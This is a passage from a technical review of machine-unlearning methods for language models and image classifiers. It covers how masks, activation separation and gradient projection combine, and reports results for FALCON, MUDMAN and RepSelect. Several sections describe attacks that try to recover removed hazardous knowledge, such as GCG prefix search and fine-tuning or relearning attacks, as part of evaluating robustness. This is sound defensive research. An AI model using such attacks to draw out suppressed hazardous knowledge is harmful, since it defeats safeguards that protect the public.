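where a_i and b_i are the i-th smallest losses before and after. In the two-picture example, this distance is 4.9, although the average loss has not changed. They replace the forget loss L_f in the projection with (1 − α)L_f + αW₂², and set α to 0.5. If the combined loss stays constant and every forgotten picture starts with a loss of at least m, they prove that forget accuracy after the repair cannot exceed 1/(m − log n)² for n categories at this value of α. With 20 categories and m = 8, that limit is about 4%.

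The penalty reduced recovery of the forgotten fish in new pictures from 14.3% to 2.3%, but accuracy on new pictures of the other fish also fell, from 87.0% to 78.2%. Cheng and colleagues aimed for the lowest possible forget accuracy, although a model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish. Their method also had an advantage over the baselines because it used information about which retained examples were adjacent to the forget set and trained on those examples separately.

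## Which design choices let the methods be combined?

Parameter selection, activation separation and gradient projection act at different points in training, so a developer can use more than one. Whether they work together depends on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that turns a gradient into a change in the weights) and the order of the operations.

### Six slots

An unlearning method has to settle six things, which can be treated as slots to fill:

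- the loss
- the layer whose activations the loss uses
- the weights that may change
- any correction of the update, such as projection
- the optimiser
- any repair training afterwards

The table shows how four methods fill them.

| Method | Loss | Layer used | Weights | Correction | Optimiser | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Random labelling and a retain loss | Output | Half, by forget gradient | None | Any | None |
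| RMU | Random target for the forget set, old activations for the retain set | One hidden layer | That layer and the two before it | None | Any | None |
| DEL | None; it resets weights | – | Channels, by weight times gradient | None | Any | Training on the retain set |
| FALCON | Contrastive | One hidden layer | The same layer | Projection if the gradients conflict | Sophia | None |

Hu and colleagues' FALCON fills the most slots. Its forget loss moves activations away from their old values and towards a random vector with the main directions of the activations subtracted. Its optimiser, Sophia, rescales the update using estimates of the loss's curvature.

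In *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) describe a similar structure for image classifiers. They treat a method as an unlearning loss and a constraint that protects performance, each with its own dataset, plus a rule for combining the two gradients and an optional mask. They could therefore test five mask options, including no mask, with each of three unlearning methods.

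In principle, a developer can combine methods that fill different slots. RMU, for example, has no correction step, so projection could fill that slot. Methods that fill the same slot are alternatives, although two forget losses can be added, as CLReg and SimNPO are. The losses then share one update, and the developer has to decide how much weight each gets.

Some methods fill two slots at once. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MUDMAN, which changes a weight only if its unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign. This rule both selects weights and corrects the update, so it leaves little or nothing for projection to do. In the three-weight example, the forget gradient is (3, 1, 2) and the retain gradient is (1, 1, 0). Gradient ascent minimises the negative of the forget loss, so its unlearning gradient is (−3, −1, −2). No weight has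 matching signs, so the rule freezes all three, whereas projection alone would give the step (1, −1, 2).

### Masking before or after projecting

Suppose a mask allows only the first and third weights to change. The result depends on when the developer applies it.

| Procedure | Ascent step | Forget loss | Retain loss | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project, then mask | (1, 0, 2) | +7 | +1 | Fixed |
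| Mask the forget gradient, then project | (1.5, −1.5, 2) | +7 | 0 | Moves |
| Mask both gradients, then project | (0, 0, 2) | +4 | 0 | Fixed |

In the projected step, the first two weights' effects on the retain loss cancel. Applying the mask afterwards removes the second weight's change, so the first weight's effect remains and the retain loss rises. Masking only the forget gradient before projection makes the projection change a weight that should stay fixed. Masking both gradients before projection limits the calculation to the trainable weights and gives the steepest step of its length that satisfies both the mask and the retain-gradient constraint.

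The order of masking and projection makes no difference if the projection treats each weight matrix separately, as GU's does, and the mask freezes whole matrices. The order matters for masks that select individual weights, like SalUn's.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* analyses a selection rule that would produce exactly this mask by freezing weights whose combined forget and retain gradient is small. If the two gradients count equally, the combined gradient in the example is (−3, −1, −2) + (1, 1, 0) = (−2, 0, −2), so the rule freezes the second weight. The paper extends its proof about conflicting directions to such weights, where two sizeable gradients nearly cancel. But freezing the second weight can make projection less effective. The proof also doesn't fully explain SalUn, which scores weights by the forget gradient alone.

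### How an adaptive optimiser undoes orthogonality

Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v shortens the steps of weights whose gradients are usually large.

This rescaling can undo a projection. Suppose Adam multiplies the three weights' steps by 1, 0.5 and 1. The projected step (1, −1, 2) becomes (1, −0.5, 2), which raises the retain loss by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying all three by the same number, as clipping the step's total length does, would keep the step orthogonal.

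The solution is to include the scales in the projection. If D is the diagonal matrix of scales, the corrected step is

D g_f − (g_f · D g_r / g_r · D g_r) D g_r

Here D g_f is (3, 0.5, 2) and D g_r is (1, 0.5, 0). The fraction is 3.5 / 1.5, or 7/3, so the step is (2/3, −2/3, 2). This step again leaves the retain loss unchanged, and it raises the forget loss by 5.3. It is the case of GU's theorem where H is the inverse of D.

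GU's published algorithm differs slightly from this. It divides the gradients by √v, projects, multiplies by √v and passes the result to Adam, which divides by √v again. In the example, this gives (0.4, −0.8, 2), which lowers the retain loss by 0.4. If Adam halved the first weight's step instead of the second's, the same procedure would raise the retain loss by 0.4. Using the fourth root of v instead of √v before and after the projection would make the change in retain loss exactly zero, and it matches the matrix in Zhou and colleagues' ablation.

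That ablation compared ordinary projection with projection using Adam's scales, on TOFU with SimNPO. In Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary projection reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.39 to 0.21. Adam's scales reduced it further to 0.17 and raised extraction strength on the retain set from 0.76 to 0.78. GU helped about as much with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale each weight. Matching the projection to the optimiser therefore seems useful, but most of the gain came from projection itself.

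Adam can also cancel the effect of partial projection, a problem that Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) identified in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. Suppose a gradient has a component of 0.4 along a direction protected to preserve earlier tasks, and the method halves it to 0.2. If Adam computes both averages from the reduced gradient, √v eventually halves too. The step is then proportional to 0.2 / 0.2, the same as 0.4 / 0.4 without protection.

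Their remedy is to compute m from the projected gradient and v from the raw one, which gives 0.2 / 0.4. In a 256-million-parameter language model trained on eight domains in turn, the forgetting score was 12.6 without projection, 11.0 with projection alone and 9.1 with the remedy. When the domains overlapped heavily, the remedy at a fixed projection strength was worse than no projection (14.1 against 13.2). It worked there only when the projection strength also adapted to the overlap, which brought the score to 9.4. The analysis is exact only for directions that coincide with single weights. The remedy also doesn't restore orthogonality by itself, because Adam still rescales each weight differently.

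### Momentum and weight decay

Momentum adds earlier steps to the current one. Those steps were orthogonal to earlier retain gradients, so the combined step may not be orthogonal to the current one. Suppose the previous retain batch had the gradient (0, 1, 1) and the projected step was (3, −0.5, 0.5). Averaging that step with the current one gives (2, −0.75, 1.25), which raises the current retain loss by 1.25. Momentum can also move a weight after a mask has frozen it, unless the developer resets the momentum.

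Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In optimisers that apply it separately from the gradient, setting a frozen weight's gradient to zero does not stop the decay. At 0.01% per step, a weight of 0.40 shrinks to 0.36 after 1,000 steps. The decay is also orthogonal to the retain gradient only by chance.

A developer can avoid all of these problems by correcting the optimiser's step instead of the gradient passed to it. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) did this for a network learning six Atari games in turn, because passing projected gradients into Adam had made the network forget the earlier games. In the three-weight example, Adam's step for the raw forget gradient is (3, 0.5, 2), and projecting it gives (1.25, −1.25, 2), which leaves the retain loss unchanged.

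Projecting Adam's step doesn't guarantee that forgetting continues. Suppose a model has two weights, with a forget gradient of (2, 1), a retain gradient of (1, 1) and Adam scales of 1 and 3. Adam's step is then (2, 3). Projecting it to be perpendicular to the retain gradient gives (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the forget loss by 0.5 when it should rise. Including the scales in the projection gives (0.75, −0.75), which raises the loss by 0.75.

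### Selected weights must affect the activations

A loss on a hidden layer's activations produces no gradient for weights after that layer. Suppose a developer combines a SalUn mask with a forget loss on the seventh of 32 layers. If the layers are the same size and the mask selects weights evenly across them, 78% of the selected weights get no forget gradient. If the retain loss uses the model's output, those weights will still change, but only in response to the retain set.

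When parameter selection is combined with activation separation, the developer should score weights using the same forget loss that will train them. Only weights at or before the layer whose activations that loss uses should be scored. SalUn's usual score measures a weight's effect on the model's prediction of the correct label, which may have little to do with its effect on a hidden activation. FALCON avoids a mismatch between the trained weights and the loss by training the same layer whose activations its loss uses.

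### Selections can go out of date

Activation separation changes activations that other parts of the method may depend on. For example, *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) computes its protected directions once, from the original model's activations. A layer's protected directions stay accurate only while its inputs stay the same. If training changes earlier layers, the retain set's inputs to that layer may move into unprotected directions. A retain loss that keeps retain-set activations close to their original values slows this drift.

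MUDMAN and *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* both recompute the selection at every step, which keeps it current. But a selection based on one batch is noisy. For every weight of an image classifier, Dine and colleagues estimated how likely the true forget and retain gradients were to have the same sign. The signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the remaining half, the batch gave almost no information about whether they agreed.

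This noise can make a combination fail. When Dine and colleagues added a simple sign-agreement mask to gradient ascent with a retain loss, test accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, fell from 94.8% to 76.0%. A version of the mask that accounted for the noise kept accuracy at 93.4%. A mask that fails with one loss may still work with another. With random labelling on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 92.2% with the simple mask and 92.8% without it.

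MUDMAN reduces the noise by comparing signs with a running average of retain gradients, but the average responds more slowly when the gradients change. Changing the mask between steps also weakens its guarantee, because even if only 10% of the weights can change at each step, most of the network may have changed by the end.

### A mask can leave less room for projection

A mask and a projection both limit the forgetting step, so together they may leave little of it. In the three-weight example, projection keeps 43% of the step's forgetting without a mask, but 31% with a mask that lets only the first and third weights change.

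Protecting a layer's inputs can leave no room for an update, a problem that *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) also notes in continual learning. A mask on those inputs makes this more likely. When the forget and retain gradients are directly opposed, *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) continues forgetting by projecting only if the conflict exceeds a tolerance, which allows some damage to performance on the retained data.

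Good layer selection can reduce the conflict between the forget and retain gradients before projection begins. In Mistral-7B, Hu and colleagues compared the layer where forget-set and retain-set activations shared the least information with the layer where they shared the most. The cosine between the two gradients stayed near zero in the layer with the least shared information but varied widely in the other, where it was often negative. This supports combining layer selection with projection, although it compares only two layers of one model.

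### Comparable gradients and consistent retain data

When a method combines several losses, the one with the largest gradient can dominate the update. Forget gradients may also shrink as unlearning proceeds. MUDMAN therefore divides the unlearning gradient by its total length before applying its mask. If a mask or projection removed almost all of the gradient, normalising afterwards would scale the tiny remainder back up to full length.

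The parts of a combined method also need consistent retain data. If a mask measures retain importance on Wikipedia text but the projection uses biology text, the two protect different knowledge. Choosing this data is harder with RMU, because RMU works better with a retain set unlike the forget set, while projection protects subjects closely related to the forget set only if the retain sample includes them.

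The combined methods must also use the same retain loss. GU avoids computing the forget gradient separately by subtracting the retain gradient from the total gradient. It uses the gradient of the KL divergence from the original model as the retain gradient, so the subtraction is exact only if the method it is combined with uses the same retain loss on the same batch. If that method uses a cross-entropy retain loss, part of its retain gradient stays in the estimated forget gradient, and projection may then remove updates that would help repair performance on the retain data.

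The activation-based retain losses in RMU and FALCON share a weakness of GU's divergence: their gradient is zero before the first step, so projection has no retain gradient to use there. Their reference must also stay fixed at the original model throughout unlearning. *MAAT* (2026), which begins with a projection phase, fixes its reference to the model's state before unlearning. If the reference moved with the model, the retain loss in each phase would not penalize damage done by the previous one.

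### Simultaneous and sequential use

The methods can be used simultaneously, so that every update passes through all of them, or sequentially, so that one finishes before the next begins. Sequential use avoids most conflicts within a step, but a later method can undo the effects of an earlier one, as the repair stage partly did in the fish experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The first stage also changes the model, so masks and protected directions need to be recomputed for the second.

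Separate stages may depend on each other's settings. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on an unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference, tested this by joining the erase phase of one entry to the repair phase of another. When it replaced the repair phase of one entry, Seif, with ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell slightly, but within the margin of error. The report says that retuning both phases after joining them should give better results, though it did not test this.

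Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, define two measures for methods applied one after another. Both use a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Order-free error is one minus the score for the better order, although their printed formula uses the worse one. Order sensitivity is the absolute difference between the scores for the two orders. If applying method A first gives a score of 0.60 and applying B first gives 0.75, the order-free error is 0.25 and the order sensitivity is 0.15. They tested 417 combinations of unlearning, knowledge editing and compression, and found that the order often changed the results greatly. They also found that general performance was a poor guide to whether two methods worked together.

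### A checklist for a new combination

1. List what fills each of the six slots, and when the method computes each mask, protected direction and reference.
2. Check what share of the selected weights get a gradient from the forget loss.
3. Save the weights before and after a full optimiser step. Confirm that frozen weights have not moved, and measure the cosine between the actual change and the retain gradient. Repeat this on a new retain batch.
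4. Record how much of the forgetting step remains after the mask and the projection. If almost nothing remains, relax one of them.
5. Recompute the mask and protected directions partway through, and measure how far they differ from the ones in use.
6. Run every subset of the parts. With selection, separation and projection, this means eight versions, including one with none of them. Add a random mask of the same size as a control.
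7. Give each version the same tuning budget, then compare them at equal forgetting or equal damage. Settings tuned for one part alone may not suit the combination.
8. For sequential methods, test both orders.
9. Test whether each part still does its own job. For activation separation, this means measuring entanglement and running a probe or relearning test, with a retrained model for comparison where possible.
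10. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and use an equivalence test before concluding that a part makes no difference.

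## What have experiments with combined methods found?

Researchers report gains in most experiments with combined methods, but few of these experiments show which part of the method produced the gains. FALCON is the most relevant method for language models because it combines parameter selection, activation separation and gradient projection. Hu and colleagues released it in February 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

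### How FALCON works

FALCON first selects the layer where forget-set and retain-set activations share the least information, and keeps that choice throughout. Hu and colleagues usually train between one and three layers. They record the forget set's activations at the selected layer and use singular value decomposition to find the K strongest directions, v_1 to v_K. The target for unlearning is a random vector r with these directions weakened:

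u = r − w Σ (r · v_i) v_i

With w = 1, the target is orthogonal to all K directions. The method can also perturb the target or pass it through a nonlinear function before scaling it to length one.

Let h be the model's current activation for a forget-set example, and let h_1, h_2 and so on be the original model's activations on forget-set text, all scaled to length one. The forget loss is

L_f = average of −log [exp(h · u / τ) / (exp(h · u / τ) + Σ exp(h · h_z / τ))]

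where the sum runs over the original activations h_z, and τ is 0.7. The loss is low when h points towards the target and away from the old activations. For example, with one old activation that is orthogonal to the target, the loss starts at 1.64 when h still equals the old activation. It falls to 0.21 once h has turned to match the target.

FALCON scales the activations to length one, so it cannot lower its loss by making them longer, which is how RMU seems to work. The retain loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the current and original activations. It also ignores length, so doubling the length of a retain-set activation would not increase it.

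FALCON projects the forget gradient only when it conflicts with the retain gradient, meaning that the cosine between them is negative. In a conflict, it also lowers the forget gradient's weight from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the retain gradient's weight from 1.2 to 1.5. The Sophia optimiser then rescales the combined gradient and updates the model.

### Results against RMU and SSD

The main experiments removed biological and cyber knowledge from several chat models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Zephyr-7B and Yi-6B. Random guessing would score 25%.

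| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, no unlearning | 63.7 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr, SSD | 53.1 | 43.2 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| Zephyr, FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
| Yi, no unlearning | 65.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| Yi, SSD | 55.1 | 43.7 | 53.8 |
| Yi, RMU | 50.8 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| Yi, FALCON | 27.7 | 25.3 | 60.3 |

For each method, Hu and colleagues prioritized settings that preserved general performance, then reported the best forgetting they could get. On Zephyr, FALCON and RMU had the same MMLU score, but FALCON came closer to chance on hazardous questions. FALCON's lead was much larger on Yi, where the measured layers were more entangled. On Mistral-7B, FALCON scored 28.0% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 34.1% for RMU.

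The choice of layer probably doesn't explain this lead. Hu and colleagues ran RMU at layer 7, which is the layer in RMU's original settings and the one their own selection rule favoured. The optimiser might explain some of it, because FALCON used Sophia here. But FALCON also did better on TOFU, where every method used a simpler first-order optimiser. After unlearning twenty authors, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a forget quality of 0.52 with FALCON, 0.02 with NPO and almost zero with RMU. Model utility was 0.60 with FALCON, the same as before unlearning.

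On MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and books, FALCON forgot more than a retrained model would. Answers to questions about forgotten news articles were scored by their word overlap with the correct answers. The original model scored 0.64, the retrained model 0.33, RMU 0.48 and FALCON 0.02. FALCON was as far below the retrained model as the original model was above it, so RMU did better on this measure by the standard of matching retraining. FALCON's low score would suit a developer who wanted to block the information.

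The average MMLU score also hides large drops in accuracy on subjects close to the forget set. On Yi, accuracy on computer security fell from 72% to 23%, slightly below random guessing. Virology fell from 47% to 31%, and high-school biology from 78% to 68%. The retain set was WikiText, so the projection was unlikely to protect these subjects in particular.

Hu and colleagues tested FALCON against enhanced GCG, an automated search for a prefix that draws out the forgotten answers. On Yi, the attack raised RMU's biology score from 50.8% to 58.5%, but FALCON's only from 27.7% to 28.1%. They also applied the model's output matrix to its intermediate activations, and accuracy stayed close to chance. For both tests, they updated the model on each forget-set example individually to make the separation more thorough. Neither attack involves further training, so the results don't show how well FALCON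 would withstand fine-tuning.

### What FALCON's ablation can show

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to measure its contribution. Hu and colleagues did this on Yi-6B.

| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.5% | 60.3% |
| Contrastive loss replaced | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| No gradient projection | 27.4% | 58.4% |
| Plain random target | 27.6% | 57.6% |

The contrastive loss caused nearly all of the forgetting. The first version of the paper describes the loss that replaced it as a mean squared error loss, and the October 2025 revision describes it as RMU's loss, which is also a squared error. The table doesn't show whether the WMDP score covers all the questions or only some. If it covers all of them, the replacement caused almost no forgetting, because the original model scored 51.0% overall. If it covers only biology, the replacement did about as well as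 RMU, which scored 50.8%.

Projection had no visible effect on forgetting but preserved 1.9 points of MMLU accuracy. The standard error of each MMLU score is about 0.4 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference, but that error doesn't include variation between training runs. Removing the strongest forget-set directions from the target preserved more accuracy, 2.7 points, so the choice of target also helped protect general knowledge.

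Neither version of the paper includes an ablation with a different layer. The closest evidence comes from TOFU, where the rule selected layer 3 whether it used 10% or 100% of the samples. Hu and colleagues state that this layer also gave the best results, but they don't report scores for other layers. Selecting the layer took 67 seconds on the smallest sample and 260 seconds on the full set, while FALCON's ten epochs of training took 14 seconds. The selection could still save time over trying many layers, particularly on larger models.

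The ablation also doesn't test each part alone. It measures what projection adds to a method that already has layer selection and a contrastive loss, but not what projection would add to either one separately. The results therefore can't establish whether the gains from the three parts are additive.

### Do layer selection and projection overlap?

FALCON's measurements suggest that layer selection avoids some of the gradient conflict that projection would otherwise remove, because conflict in Mistral-7B was small in the layer with the least shared information. At a fixed learning rate, projecting against one retain gradient removes a fraction cos²θ of the step's first-order forgetting, where θ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. That fraction is 1% at a cosine of −0.1 and 36% at −0.6. Projection therefore has little effect once the developer has found a layer with almost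 no conflict.

The ablation still found that projection in the selected layer helped. One possible reason is that Yi's layers were more entangled than Mistral's, so more conflict may have remained. Small conflicts can also add up over many steps.

A third possibility is the change in gradient weights. If the cosine fluctuates around zero, it will be negative on many steps, and on those steps FALCON lowers the ratio of forget weight to retain weight from 0.67 to 0.33. This protects the retain set much more, even when the projection changes almost nothing. If the version without projection also lacked this reweighting, the 1.9 points would reflect the combined effect of projection and reweighting.

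Researchers could directly test whether the benefit of projection depends on the layer by running FALCON with and without projection in both the most and the least entangled layers, keeping the gradient weights fixed. If projection helped much more in the most entangled layer, a developer who had already chosen a good layer could probably leave projection out.

### Methods designed as add-ons

Running an existing method with and without an add-on shows the effect of that one part more clearly. In such tests, adding the projection method GU or the contrastive loss CLReg usually helped.

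Using CLReg and GU together might yield less than the sum of their separate gains, because CLReg reduces the overlap between activations and so may leave less gradient conflict for GU to remove. An experiment to measure this would need to compare four versions of the same method: unmodified, with CLReg, with GU and with both.

CLReg also helped when it ran as a separate first stage, even though the total number of epochs stayed the same. But replacing the repair phase of one entry in the NeurIPS unlearning competition made no clear difference.

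### MUDMAN: masks, normalisation and an adversary

In June 2025, Sondej and colleagues released MUDMAN, which combines unlearning methods for language models. To choose its components, they tested dozens in hundreds of small experiments and kept the ones that made unlearning hardest to reverse.

MUDMAN periodically copies the main model to create an "adversary", then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the retain gradient on a batch of text, add it to a running average, and update the main model against that average.
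2. Train the adversary on forget-set text, so that it recovers what the main model has lost.
3. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary and divide it by its total length.
4. Set the gradient to zero for every weight where its sign differs from that of the averaged retain gradient, then apply the rest to the main model.

Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning makes knowledge dormant, and that once the knowledge stops affecting the output, gradients can no longer be used to locate it. Training the adversary reactivates the knowledge so that later steps can keep removing it. This use of an adversary is a form of meta-learning, in which training is designed around how someone will later train the model.

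The sign rule is stricter than projection. Suppose the model descends both losses, with an unlearning gradient of (2, −1, 3) and a retain gradient of (1, 2, −1). The two gradients have matching signs only for the first weight.

| Step | Fall in unlearning loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, −(2, −1, 3) | 14 | +3 |
| Sign mask, −(2, 0, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| Projection, −(2.5, 0, 2.5) | 12.5 | 0 |

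To first order, per unit of step size, the sign mask loses most of the forgetting but also lowers the retain loss. Projection keeps almost all of the forgetting and leaves the retain loss unchanged.

MUDMAN also trains only selected weight matrices. Sondej and colleagues got the best results from training the first matrix in each feed-forward layer, or the gating matrix in models that have one. Training the query and key matrices in attention layers or the last feed-forward matrix caused a lot of damage and little forgetting. The researchers think training the first or gating matrix works best because it can switch neurons off. Once a neuron is inactive, further training can't update its incoming or outgoing weights, which makes the knowledge harder to relearn.

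### Which parts of MUDMAN mattered

Sondej and colleagues removed masking, normalisation and meta-learning one at a time, using three language models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. The forget set was either Python code or biology text. They searched for the best settings for each version, limited the damage to retained performance, and measured how much forgetting remained after further training on the forget set.

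Removing the sign mask weakened MUDMAN the most. The mask accounted for most of MUDMAN's lead of about 40% over TAR, an earlier method for resisting fine-tuning. Normalisation and meta-learning usually helped too. In a few cases, a version without one of them matched or slightly beat the full method, but never significantly. On WMDP's biology questions, all three parts clearly contributed.

In the smallest model, normalisation had a large effect when added to the mask and the adversary. It raised the loss on Python code after relearning from 4.80 to 8.51, where a higher loss means that the model had recovered less. Normalising after the mask instead of before it gave a loss of 7.60, but the standard errors were about 0.5, so the order may not matter.

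TAR normally begins by adding noise to the activations on hazardous text, but Sondej and colleagues left this stage out when comparing TAR with MUDMAN so that both methods used a single training loop. They suggest applying different methods one after another as future work. MUDMAN's results therefore don't show whether its masks would work well after activation separation.

The relearning tests also trained on the forget set itself, and Sondej and colleagues recommend using separate facts for training and testing instead.

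### Components that failed to help

The rejected components are useful evidence because studies seldom report combinations that fail. Several bear directly on how selection and activation methods work together:

- Sondej and colleagues added a retain loss that held activations in place, similar to RMU's, and found no improvement over an ordinary retain loss.
- Deleting neurons that were active on the forget set and quiet on the retain set worked much worse than deleting individual weights. Both worked worse than methods based on gradients.
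- They also computed the unlearning gradient once, at the start, instead of using an adversary throughout. This worked about as well as meta-learning at first, but the gradient then went out of date.
- Training several adversaries was no better than training one with the same total computation.
- Pulling the adversary's weights gradually back towards the main model's greatly improved results on Python, but the benefit was unreliable on other data.

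The researchers tested most of these ideas in isolation on the smallest model, with Python as the forget set. They never tested many of them alongside meta-learning. They warn that they may have missed ideas that are useless alone but would have helped in combination.

How much each part of MUDMAN helped also depended on what the model had to forget. When the forget set was text about cruelty to animals, the mask helped somewhat, but meta-learning didn't help at all. Sondej and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that such tendencies may be less deeply embedded in the model than skills and knowledge.

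### RepSelect: shrinking the strongest directions

RepSelect, released in June 2026, replaces the sign mask with an operation on whole directions in the activations and output errors. Sondej and colleagues made this change partly because masks on individual weights allowed more damage than masks on whole rows and columns.

The method first trains a temporary low-rank adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model displays the knowledge or behaviour to be removed. With the adapter active, it adds up the forget gradient over the whole forget set without applying it. For each feed-forward matrix, singular value decomposition writes this gradient as

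G = Σ λ_i u_i v_iᵀ

where v_i is a direction in the input activations, u_i is a direction in the output errors and λ_i is the strength of the pair. The method takes the 512 strongest pairs and shrinks the gradient's component along each v_i by λ_min / λ_i, where λ_min is the smallest strength among them. It then does the same along each u_i. Finally, it removes the adapter and updates the model once.

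If the three strongest pairs have strengths of 100, 10 and 1, shrinking the input side makes all three equal to 1. Shrinking the output side as well makes them 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the strongest pair becomes the weakest. Components outside these pairs stay the same.

In the biological hazards experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect reduced the average token probability in the forgotten answers from 0.160 to 0.017. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on related material raised it only to 0.033. Under the same limit on damage, RMU left the probability at 0.159. Across all the models tested, MMLU accuracy after RepSelect stayed within 1–2% of the original.

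RepSelect was less effective on harmful tendencies. On the animal-abuse data, the probability fell from 0.156 to 0.128, then rose to 0.178 after fine-tuning. That is higher than in the original model before any fine-tuning, so RepSelect's advantage is only relative to other models that went through the same attack. Sondej and colleagues put the remaining reduction at about 13% per token and note that it compounds over a long answer. Over 50 tokens, the probability of that exact answer falls to about 0.1% of its previous value, but the model could still give a harmful answer with different wording.

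The researchers also tested an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and confined the fine-tuning to the same weaker directions. This attacker recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, reaching a probability of 0.023 on the biological material, compared with 0.033. When prompted with five worked examples, the RepSelect model answered 0.1% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 29.4% for the RMU model and 51.7% for the original model.

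### When RepSelect's parts add up

Sondej and colleagues report that shrinking both the activation side and the error side works better than shrinking one. When the directions come from the forget gradient itself, however, both operations rescale the same strengths λ_i, so using both is exactly the same as dividing by λ_i² on one side. The gain therefore shows that stronger shrinking helps, but not that activations and errors contribute different information.

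A later experiment took the directions from the retain gradient, where the two sides do differ. Shrinking only the error side barely helped, but shrinking both sides using the squared strengths worked better than shrinking either side alone in 14 of 15 model and dataset combinations. This is unusually clear evidence that two parts of an unlearning method complement each other.

The best source of directions also depended on how strongly the method shrank them. The forget set tended to be better when the method divided by λ_i, but when it divided by λ_i², the retain set was better on three of the five datasets for all three models and about equal on the other two. For example, when a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to forget facts about famous people, the probability of the answers after fine-tuning was 23.8% with retain-set directions and 37.5% with forget-set directions. A developer who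 tested the source and the amount of shrinking separately could easily pick the wrong combination.

Sondej and colleagues now recommend the version with retain-set directions and squared strengths. It approximates the update

ΔW ∝ Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹

where Σ_a and Σ_g are the covariance matrices of the retain set's activations and output errors. Under a simplified model of the curvature, this update reduces the forget loss most for a given second-order effect on the retain loss. Orthogonal gradient projection controls only the first-order effect, so the two might work well together, although the curvature-based update may already avoid many of the same directions.

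RepSelect's temporary adapter made little difference when the forget set was WMDP's biological or cyber knowledge, but without it RepSelect lost between 14% and 66% of its gain on facts about famous people, flattery and animal abuse. MUDMAN's adversary, which has a similar purpose, instead helped with biological knowledge but not with cruelty. MUDMAN takes many steps, so its adversary can reactivate knowledge that earlier steps suppressed. RepSelect takes only one step, so it has no suppressed knowledge to reactivate. This may explain why RepSelect didn't need its adapter for biology, but it doesn't explain MUDMAN's result on cruelty.

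The adapter also changes what the shrinking acts on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest gradient directions with and without it overlapped by only about half. Sondej and colleagues switched the adapter off when comparing ways of shrinking, to keep the comparisons simple, so the evidence for the recommended version comes from tests without the adapter. The main results combine the adapter with the older version. Testing the recommended version with the adapter would show whether the two improvements add up.
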